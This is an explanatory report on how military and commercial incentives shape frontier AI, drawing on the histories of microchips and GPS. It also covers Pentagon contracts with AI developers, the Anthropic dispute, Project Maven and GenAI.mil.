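# Military and commercial incentives in the development of advanced AI and dual-use infrastructure

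## What armed forces and companies want from AI, and why they share it

Advanced artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning both civilians and armed forces can use it. Private companies build the most capable systems and sell access to businesses, consumers and governments. The US military, one of these customers, wants commercial models to help with analyzing intelligence, organizing logistics and managing battles, while ordinary firms use the same models to answer complaints and write software. Sharing the models spares the state most of the cost of building them, but it also makes national defense depend on companies that serve other buyers and, in some cases, set their own rules for how anyone may use their products.

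*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy. European academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act opened the way to private power plants only in 1954. With AI, companies have led from an early stage, while researchers are still discovering what it can do and what could go wrong with it. Commercial incentives therefore shape which abilities developers work on and who gets them.

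### The basic terms

"Dual use" commonly means having both civilian and military uses, a definition that draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries. Some rules use the term more widely. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from a European think tank, cites a US regulation on pathogen research that covers any work that might affect public health, crops, the environment or national security. The brief also points to a gap in the Wassenaar controls, which leave out software that is "generally available to the public". Anyone with a credit card can use many AI models.

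A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model can lose this status when a competitor releases a better one. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train these models.

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run models, and the data centers that house them. It is the easiest of AI's main ingredients to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send, as CFG notes, whereas a large cluster of chips is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and stays in one place. Developers can own their compute or rent it from a cloud company. Compute is also dual-use, though an inspector can learn very little from a single chip. CFG mentions American universities with a few hundred advanced chips for academic research, which pose little security risk. The concern is very large clusters and what their owners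 do with them.

One model can serve both a call center and a military staff because its skills are general. Training produces a huge set of numbers, known as parameters or weights, which give the model skills such as summarizing documents, writing code and planning a series of steps. Whoever runs the model supplies everything specific to the job. A call center feeds in a customer's complaint, the order history and the refund rules, and the model drafts a reply. A logistics staff feeds in a unit's report, the stock records and the rules for moving ammunition, and the model drafts a resupply plan. The weights can be identical, but the military has to add secure data centers, connections to classified data, testing, and sometimes further training on military material.

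Armed forces and companies share some kinds of AI more than others. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, treats dual-use AI as a spectrum. Cloud services that also support military systems are at the civilian end. Targeting software for drones and missiles is at the other end. It looks purely military, but Bego suggests that oil and gas companies could use similar systems to monitor remote sites.

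The way a customer gets a model also affects who controls it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Developers of closed models keep the weights private or let selected cloud companies host them, and they set a usage policy, which is a set of rules on what customers may do. They can usually change or cut off a customer's access, which is a business risk for a bank but could be much more serious for an army at war.

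### Where the goals meet and where they clash

| | What armed forces want | What companies want |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Assured access: a guarantee that no supplier can withdraw or restrict the technology | Freedom to choose customers and to stop serving them |
| Other buyers | Exclusive use of the best systems, and denial to rivals | Many customers, at home and abroad |
| Cost | Military advantage, even at a high price | Low unit cost, with many buyers sharing the expense of development |
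| Publicity | Secrecy about abilities and operations | A good reputation with customers, investors and staff |
| Use | Authority to decide on any lawful use | A usage policy that applies to every customer |
| Performance | Capability, and reliability in combat | Capability, and reliability for millions of users |
| Theft | Protection of the weights against rival states | Protection of the weights against rival states and competitors |

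Armed forces and companies agree most clearly on wanting more capable models. A model that makes fewer mistakes with long documents is more valuable to both an insurer and a military headquarters. Theft also harms both. Someone who copies a model's weights gets for almost nothing what the developer spent billions to make. The company loses control of its product, and if the thief works for a rival state, the armed forces lose an advantage too.

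The overlap on reliability is partial and depends on who else is buying. CNAS divides the market for AI into businesses, consumers, governments and the developers' own internal use. Governments and businesses tend to avoid risk, so their demands may push developers toward safer products. Consumers often cannot judge how safe a model is, and the harm from misuse may fall on somebody else. Internal use is the hardest for a government to see. By this reasoning, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, should be fairly close to the state's preferences, because it sells mostly to businesses. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, with more than 1,000 customers on contracts above $1 million a year. But a bank worries mostly about leaked records and wrong answers, which gives it no reason to care whether a foreign army can buy the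 same model.

Once a developer has paid to train a model, each further customer, foreign or domestic, brings in revenue at a comparatively low cost. This commercial interest in selling widely conflicts with the interest of armed forces, for whom part of a system's value is that the other side doesn't have it. US policy reflects both interests. CNAS wants Washington to keep most advanced compute inside the United States and limit China's access, while encouraging other countries to build their AI on American infrastructure.

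The most open conflict so far has been over who decides how AI is used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. By June the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon also announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

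Armed forces and companies also differ in their attitudes to secrecy. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and refers readers to more highly classified material for the details. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, devoted about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks to its business.

Both sides have more competing goals than the table shows. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators, explains that as a public benefit corporation it has a legal duty to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The state wants to stay ahead of China, prevent misuse and have systems that behave as intended, and CNAS warns that a race for the lead could displace the other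 two goals.

Companies have also had reasons to want the Pentagon as a customer. For a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms. They generally found the Pentagon attractive despite its contracting rules. They wanted quick awards and negotiable terms, and disliked fixed requirements. But Bowne did the research between 2019 and 2023, before any frontier developer had revenue on the present scale.

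### How the money compares

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That maximum was about 14% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which was $1.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its commercial business had grown roughly twelvefold in a year, and $200 million was now about 1.2% of quarterly revenue, or slightly more than a day's sales.

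Spending plans show the same difference in scale. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments that the total excludes. These are long-term obligations, so they shouldn't be compared directly with a single year's military budget. Operating expenses are a fairer comparison, and Anthropic's were $17.5 billion in the third quarter.

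The Pentagon is now trying to spend a comparable amount. It requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centers and chips, slightly more than Anthropic's operating expenses of $28.1 billion for the second and third quarters of 2026 combined. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", within $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems. The two outlets may be counting different parts of the same program.

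The largest increase is for drones. The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before, for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests and evaluates drones and autonomous systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Much of that money would buy aircraft, boats and other hardware, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI models.

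Congress may never approve most of this money. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that only $1 billion of the drone group's request is in the base budget. The rest, like the funds for the AI Arsenal, is in a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that days later Senator Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation. But Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense,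 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the drone group.

Private investors also fund defense, and their spending is growing quickly, but it remains small beside private spending on commercial AI. Bego reports more than $48 billion of private defense investment in 2025, though the figure comes from a report published in August of that year and covers far more than AI. Venture-backed defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October, over twice the total for 2024. In all of 2025, large American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centers and other computing infrastructure.

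As a buyer, the Pentagon has little influence over a frontier developer, but as part of a government it can bar a company from public work and frighten off other customers. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. If customers withheld 1.2% of one quarter's revenue, the loss would equal the maximum value of the 2025 contract.

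Companies may also value government support because investors have begun to doubt that frontier AI will earn back what it costs. Bego argues that governments could feel pressure to keep the industry in business for strategic reasons. If so, even a small contract might be worth having for the relationship it builds with a government. Bego accepts that this is speculative, and budget figures cannot confirm it.

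### When should a state build its own?

A simple calculation shows why states share commercial models at all. Suppose a frontier system costs F to build. A company has already built one and sells access to the state for p, and adapting it for military use costs a. Buying then costs the state p + a, and building costs F. If the two systems are equally capable, all the state gets for the extra money is exclusive control: nobody else has the system, and no company has a say in how the state uses it. Call the value of that control V. Building makes sense only if

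V > F − (p + a).

If F = $100 billion, p = $1 billion and a = $4 billion, exclusive control would have to be worth more than $95 billion. These numbers are made up, but the scale is not absurd. A $100 billion system would use about half of the $203 billion that the Senate bill provides for all military research, development and testing in fiscal 2027.

The price of access is low because other customers pay too. If 1,000 buyers split the $100 billion equally, each would pay $100 million, whereas a state that insisted on being the only buyer would pay the full amount.

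The most important thing missing from the formula is the risk of being cut off. Let q be the chance that the company withdraws access when the state needs it, and L the damage if it does. The expected cost of buying becomes p + a + qL. With a 10% chance and damage of $200 billion, that adds $20 billion, and the threshold for building falls from $95 billion to $75 billion. A cheaper remedy would be to pay a second supplier another $5 billion for access and adaptation. If the two suppliers' decisions were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1% and the expected damage $2 billion. Buying would then cost $12 billion in total, compared with $25 billion for one supplier, and the threshold for building would rise to $88 billion. The Pentagon's move to several providers follows roughly this logic. A second supplier helps less if both rent the same data centers or object to the same military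 uses.

The formula also treats the price as fixed, but the price stays low only if sellers compete. A state that valued exclusive control at $20 billion would still rather buy than build at any price below $76 billion, so a company with no competitors could charge far more than $1 billion.

Because the frontier moves, a state that built its own system would also have to pay something like F again for the next generation, or its exclusive model would fall behind those on public sale. A government might not be able to build a system for what a company spends, since it would need to recruit many of the same engineers and find the same scarce chips.

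A state can also combine building and buying by owning the data centers and licensing the models, which is close to what the Department of War proposes. The department calls its present collection of separately purchased chip clusters inefficient and financially unsustainable. It wants a "hybrid" architecture of government-owned infrastructure alongside some facilities that contractors own and run. Owning the buildings and chips protects the state if a cloud company withdraws, but offers less protection if a developer refuses to supply its next model.

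### Four questions and three outcomes

Paying for a technology does not guarantee control of it, and arrangements that look alike in a budget can work very differently in a crisis. Four questions help distinguish these arrangements, whether they involve microchips, satellites or AI models.

- Who pays to develop the technology and to keep it running?
- Who decides how it may be used: the state, the company or a contract between them?
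- Who else can get it, including foreign customers and rival states?
- Who is served first when there is too little for everyone?

Compute is already tight, which makes the fourth question harder to overlook. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals. In a war, the armed forces might want the same chips at the same time as other customers. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the president put defense orders first.

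The answers can lead to three broad outcomes. In a concentrated outcome, a single state, company or joint project controls the most capable AI. In a competitive outcome, several independent developers sell comparable systems, and no single buyer or seller can set the terms. In a hybrid outcome, companies own AI and sell it widely, while the state holds special rights over access, use or release. Concentration can favor either the state or a company. A government that owned the only frontier system would have all the authority it wanted, whereas CNAS fears that a private monopoly could become too big to fail and so weaken the government's bargaining position. CNAS also warns that competition among many sellers makes it harder to keep powerful AI away from dangerous users or to agree on common safety practices. The market of 2026 does not fit any one outcome. CNAS finds meaningful concentration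 in both infrastructure and models, yet Anthropic's price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that it cannot set its own terms.

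## Microchips and satellite navigation: military technologies that passed to consumers

The US government once had the market power over microchips that it lacks over AI. A microchip, or integrated circuit, combines many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. In 1962 the government bought every chip that American companies sold. Five years later, other customers were spending more on chips than the government was.

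Private companies invented the microchip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working one in 1958, using the company's money, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a way to mass-produce them. The armed forces had been funding other ways to shrink electronics, including a $26 million Army program, but none of these led to the microchip, according to Slomovic (1988) in *Anteing Up*, a paper on the government's role in the industry. The programs did show companies what the military wanted to buy. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, likens the prospect of large military orders to a prize that encouraged Texas Instruments to invest its own funds.

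### How missile orders made chips cheap

Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. IBM, the semiconductor companies' largest private customer, decided against using them in its new 360 series computers. Chips made more sense in missiles and spacecraft, where weight was critical and a failed connection could ruin a mission. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

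Apollo used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile program had become the largest single chip customer. Its guidance contractor bought $16 million worth that year, about a fifth of all US chip sales.

Slomovic gives these figures for the government's purchases, which include NASA and the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon:

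| Year | Total chip sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Other purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's share fell even though its purchases grew every year. The exact shares are uncertain because the government figures for the first three years are estimates, and Mowery reproduces another series in which the 1965 share is 55%. Both series show the same steep decline, and in Mowery's the share had fallen to 10% by 1978.

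Prices fell just as quickly. Many early components had cost more than $100, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). By November 1965, industrial customers could buy a simple circuit for a dollar. Fairchild was selling a 99-cent chip that replaced about $6 worth of separate parts, wiring and labor. Hearing aids were the most important consumer use at the time. The start-up Scientific Data Systems had shipped a commercial computer built with chips in 1964, five years before IBM did, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*.

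Much of the saving came from practice, which raised the share of chips that worked. A factory processes silicon in wafers that each hold several hundred chips, and a wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work. Slomovic gives typical figures from the 1970s: about 9% of the chips on a wafer passed every stage when a product was new, and 26% when it was mature. At those rates, a 300-chip wafer would yield 27 working chips at first and 78 later. If the wafer cost $1,000 to process, the cost per working chip would fall from about $37 to about $13.

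For early semiconductors as a whole, Mowery cites an estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time cumulative output doubled. If r is the fall with each doubling, the unit cost after output has grown n-fold is

C(n) = C(1) × (1 − r)^(log₂ n).

Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and civilian customers will pay no more than $10. If the cost falls 25% each time cumulative production doubles, it reaches about $10 after eight doublings, when the industry has made 256 times as many chips as it had at the start. Until then, a company that relied on civilian customers would lose money on nearly every chip. A missile program willing to pay more than $100 per chip removes the loss, and later customers benefit from the lower cost.

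The military also made its suppliers share designs and production methods with competitors. It required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another American company that could make an identical chip, so that its missiles would not depend on a single factory. It was also willing to buy from newcomers. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of all semiconductor sales. Mowery concludes that purchasing was at least as important as research funding in shaping the industry.

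Civilian demand for microchips might have developed without military orders, only later. Texas Instruments saw the chip's commercial potential from the start. Europe is a rough comparison because its governments spent less, gave more of their research money to universities and state laboratories, and bought mainly from established defense suppliers. But Europe also had a smaller computer industry, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of military orders.

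Although the government spent heavily on the technology, it gained little control over who used it. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, feared that the military would classify it, and showed it to senior officers in 1948 partly to find out whether it would. The officers did not ask for secrecy, and the armed forces later helped pay to distribute technical papers on transistors to industry. Anyone who bought a chip could use it without further help from the manufacturer or permission from the Pentagon.

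### How commercial chips overtook military ones

Military and aerospace customers accounted for half of US semiconductor sales in 1960 and 10% in 1979, excluding companies that made chips for their own use. These customers wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and they expected manufacturers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. This made them difficult to supply, and manufacturers preferred the larger commercial market. Intel's 1971 microprocessor, which put a whole processor on one chip, grew out of demand from calculator makers, and the military played no direct part in its development.

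By the late 1970s, the chips in newly deployed weapons were ten or more years behind those on the commercial market, and the gap was widening, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). To catch up, the Pentagon's VHSIC program began paying teams of defense and semiconductor companies in 1980 to develop faster chips for military uses such as radar and missile guidance. The program was originally planned to last six years and cost slightly more than $200 million, but it lasted ten years and cost about $918 million.

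Congress's auditors at the GAO (1985) found that contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned types of chip by December 1984, most of them in small quantities. Initial estimates were that fewer than 2% of the chips produced would work and that each would cost about $5,000. The Pentagon wanted to subsidize production until the cost fell to $500. But it also predicted that the cost would fall to $1,500 without the subsidy, and more than a dozen other companies were investing in similar chips without program funding. GAO advised against spending a further $62.2 million to encourage weapon designers to use the chips, and later recorded that the Pentagon had not followed this advice.

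The contractors eventually made the chips work, but few were used in weapons. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards that used them. The managers of other weapon programs did not want to risk their budgets on expensive, untried parts, a risk that the managers of Minuteman II had taken a generation earlier. Mowery judges that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives. The program office called it a success, pointing to advances in manufacturing and to VHDL, a language that engineers still use to describe chip designs.

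The Pentagon and the companies in VHSIC also disagreed over who should have the technology. The Pentagon wanted to share it among defense contractors but restrict its commercial use, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy it. The companies, which had invested about $300 million of their own money, wanted to sell the technology commercially and keep it from their competitors. IBM combined its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the Pentagon could not force it to share. Intel refused to take part, and in 1988 it was preparing to release a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

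The Pentagon had come to depend on a healthy commercial chip industry. In 1987 fourteen companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to help American chipmakers compete with Japan. The federal government initially provided half of its $200 million annual budget, mainly through the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The government was subsidizing commercial manufacturing because military orders could no longer sustain the industry.

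In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry, who had been the Pentagon's head of research when VHSIC began, issued a memorandum telling the services to describe the performance they needed and to use commercial standards wherever practical. Programs now had to justify an exception before imposing a detailed military specification. This gave the armed forces access to newer and cheaper parts, but left them dependent on products whose design and lifespan were determined by other customers. A manufacturer might stop making a chip after a few years, even though the aircraft that used it flew for decades.

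### Satellite navigation and the degraded signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) reached consumers by a different route. The Pentagon began developing it in 1973 and still operates it. Taxpayers pay for the satellites, and anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal for free.

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signals from at least four satellites take to arrive, converts the delays into distances and calculates its position. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths of a second causes a distance error of about 30 meters.

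The military used this sensitivity to keep the best accuracy for itself. Under a policy called Selective Availability, which began in 1990, it added small, changing errors to the civilian signal. Military receivers had the keys to remove them. Civilian receivers were accurate to within about 100 meters horizontally 95% of the time, which was good enough for a ship in open water but often not for finding the right street.

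President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals on the night of May 1, 2000. Civilian accuracy improved to about 20 meters, and often better, and users didn't need to buy new receivers.

By then the deliberate errors protected less than they had in 1990. The US Coast Guard was running stations at precisely known locations that measured the error and broadcast corrections to ships, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part introduced. The policy had also hindered the armed forces. In the 1991 Gulf War they had too few military receivers and bought commercial ones, so the Pentagon switched off the errors.

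There were also commercial reasons. A better signal would help American receiver makers, and Europe was planning a rival system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the US military. Clinton had already promised in 1996 to end the degradation of the civilian signal within ten years. The military accepted the change in 2000 because it had shown that it could deny the signal in a chosen region without degrading it worldwide.

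The United States still owns and runs the GPS satellites, keeps separate encrypted signals for its forces and can jam the civilian signal in a war zone. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to use Selective Availability, the feature that had made the civilian signal less accurate. This concession was harder to reverse than a promise not to use the feature would have been. Even so, the government kept far more control over GPS than over chips, because a GPS receiver is useless without the satellites' signals.

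### Does defense research draw in private money?

Chips and GPS are famous because they succeeded. To find out whether military spending generally encourages private research, economists need data that include the failures. They also have to separate cause from effect. Governments may fund industries that are already growing quickly, where private research would have risen anyway. Governments may also rescue industries in trouble, which would make public funding look less effective than it is.

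*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) compares privately funded research with earlier government funding, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. To separate cause from effect, it uses changes in the defense research funding that each industry could be expected to receive. When a country increases its military research budget because of a war, for example, aerospace will usually gain more than food processing, whether or not aerospace companies were about to expand their own research. If private research then rises more in aerospace, military funding is a likely cause.

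In the 2019 version of their paper, Moretti and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries, and that the extra private research due to defense spending raised productivity.

For defense research alone, the increase was 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank. This is larger than it may seem, because companies spend more on research than the military does. The extra private spending for each dollar of defense research is

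0.43 × (private research ÷ defense research).

ITIF calculated that $70 billion of US defense research spending in 2004 led to about $71 billion of private research spending.

The early chip industry depended more on purchases than on grants. A 2012 paper by the economist Mirko Draca found that military purchasing under President Reagan significantly boosted innovation, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank.

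However, an increase in private research does not show that the research is useful to civilians, because companies often spend their own money to win military contracts. The $300 million that contractors put into VHSIC would count as private research, though much of it went into chips for military systems. Those companies also assigned some of their best designers to the work, who could have been designing commercial products. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) reported that VHSIC absorbed virtually all of the Pentagon's research money for silicon chips in the 1980s.

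Slomovic cites a 1977 MIT study that supports this objection. It found that defense-funded semiconductor research had produced far fewer patents than commercial research, and that a much smaller proportion of the defense-funded patents had any commercial use. However, companies outside VHSIC were developing similar chips with their own money, which suggests that the program had not strayed very far from commercial demand. The productivity gains that Moretti and colleagues found also make it unlikely that most of the extra research was wasted. But their estimate is an average, so a government cannot use it to predict whether a particular program will be another Minuteman II or another VHSIC.

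Minuteman II needed small, reliable chips, which civilians also wanted once they became affordable. VHSIC chips, by contrast, cost more because they had to meet military requirements that most civilian customers did not have. Military demand probably helps consumers most when price is the main thing keeping them from buying.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Investors paid to develop frontier AI models, and consumers and businesses bought access before the Pentagon was a significant customer, so the industry did not need an early military buyer like the Minuteman II missile program. The US government bought all the microchips on sale in 1962, but its AI contracts are small compared with what frontier developers earn from other customers. If the Pentagon stopped buying frontier models, developers would still have most of their customers and most of their reasons to cut costs.

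Private money funded AI models first, but their developers built on decades of public spending on computing, much of it military. Mowery cites an estimate that federal funds paid for 59% of the computer research at seven large American companies between 1949 and 1959. The internet also began as a federal program. This spending does not give the state a special claim on the models.

The estimates of Moretti and colleagues don't help much in predicting what military spending on AI will do now. If the Pentagon spent $3 billion on AI research and companies spent $300 billion, the estimates would imply $43 of extra private research for every dollar of defense research, which is hard to believe. They come from industries where public funding was large enough to affect what companies did, whereas $3 billion would be 1% of what AI companies were already spending.

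The chip industry after 1980 is a closer match because the Pentagon is again a small customer in a market that moves faster than its programs, and it is again trying to adapt commercial products. The proposed AI Arsenal of government-owned data centers would still rely on commercial technology, so it resembles Perry's memorandum more than VHSIC. A program to train a separate military frontier model would carry more of VHSIC's risks, since commercial models could surpass it before it was ready.

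Early military orders could still matter where private demand is weak. If Congress provides much of the money the Pentagon wants for drones, the military could pay for the early learning in cheap autonomous aircraft and boats. Military orders may play the same role in countries with little private AI investment. In a paper for Chatham House, Bego argues that defense spending could help smaller AI industries mature, and cites Silicon Valley's origins in military contracts as a precedent.

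GPS is a more useful comparison than microchips for understanding who controls AI, but the roles are reversed. The Pentagon ran the satellites and, for ten years, gave civilian users a worse signal than its own. The developer of a closed AI model runs the service and can keep its best version for internal use, while the Pentagon is one of the customers. Civilian GPS users eventually got around the restriction by broadcasting corrections, but a customer cannot as easily turn a weaker model into a stronger one.

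## From Project Maven to GenAI.mil: how consumer AI entered the US armed forces

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock, and nobody ever looked at the footage. Satellites make the problem worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Project Maven turned to computer vision, software that learns from labeled pictures to find objects such as vehicles and people. Technology companies had the best computer vision software, so the Pentagon asked them for help.

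The Pentagon now buys much more general products. Since December 2025, its staff have been able to use GenAI.mil, a website with versions of public chatbots, for paperwork and other unclassified tasks. Commercial language models also run inside the Maven Smart System, the software officers use to find and strike targets.

### Google leaves, and other companies take its place

Google was an early partner in Project Maven. Thousands of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, and some resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract. It also pledged to keep its AI out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

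The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. Palantir, which sells software for combining data from many sources, became the main one. ECS Federal, a technology staffing company, received a $142 million contract for work on drone and satellite surveillance. The public record of that contract was later deleted, which the Pentagon justified on national security grounds, according to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*.

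Palantir's software grew into the Maven Smart System. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system had about 20,000 users. It had more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. Every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations in each region, was already using it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Pentagon wants $2.3 billion for the system and a related one in fiscal 2027. The Marine Corps expanded its licenses on October 1, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

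Google's withdrawal therefore changed who did the work but had little visible effect on the Pentagon's ability to get it done. Google gave up the revenue and any say in how the project developed. In 2025 it dropped its pledge and accepted a new Pentagon contract. OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024.

A supplier's refusal matters more when the customer needs longer to replace it. In 2018 the Pentagon could choose from many companies that knew computer vision. In early 2026 Maven's language features relied on Anthropic's model, Claude, which was harder to replace on classified networks. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon began moving to other developers. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work, and it had finished moving Maven months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified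 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic's refusal had more force than Google's because the Pentagon needed several months of effort to work around it. It also gave the Pentagon a reason to sign up several developers at once, so the next one to refuse will probably have less leverage.

Employees saw this weakness, and in February 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. A joint refusal would have been much harder for the Pentagon to get around. But on February 27 OpenAI completed an agreement covering classified networks, while saying that it also ruled out these uses. A week later, protesters put model killer robots in front of the Capitol. By May 1 DefenseScoop was reporting classified agreements with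 eight companies, including Google. Unlike the staff protest of 2018, this one did not deprive the Pentagon of a supplier. It may have influenced the limits that OpenAI announced, but the published documents do not show whether it did.

### What the companies agreed to in 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, announced its contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the office had not specified which missions the companies would support.

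More than 400 pages of contract documents became public in 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work covered logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

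All four contracts include a two-way exchange of information, whereas an ordinary business customer pays for access and learns about new features when everybody else does. The Pentagon can learn what a developer's models are good at before planning around them, and the developer can learn which military problems are worth solving. That knowledge may be worth more to the developer than the fee, because it helps win later contracts.

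OpenAI also agreed to send its own engineers to help government staff install and use its system. Under the February 2026 amendment, these engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military AI, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. She also doubted the companies' "red lines", since they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". But that phrase could mean weapons or a software agent that orders spare parts, and the government blacked out too much of the text for outsiders to tell which.

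It also blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. However, The Intercept had so far obtained documents covering classified use only from OpenAI's contract, so the other companies may have similar, unreleased terms.

The most disputed wording is a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines to do what a user asks. It appears in one version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) also reports on a document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI replied that the released version was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept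 had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that P00003 was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation.

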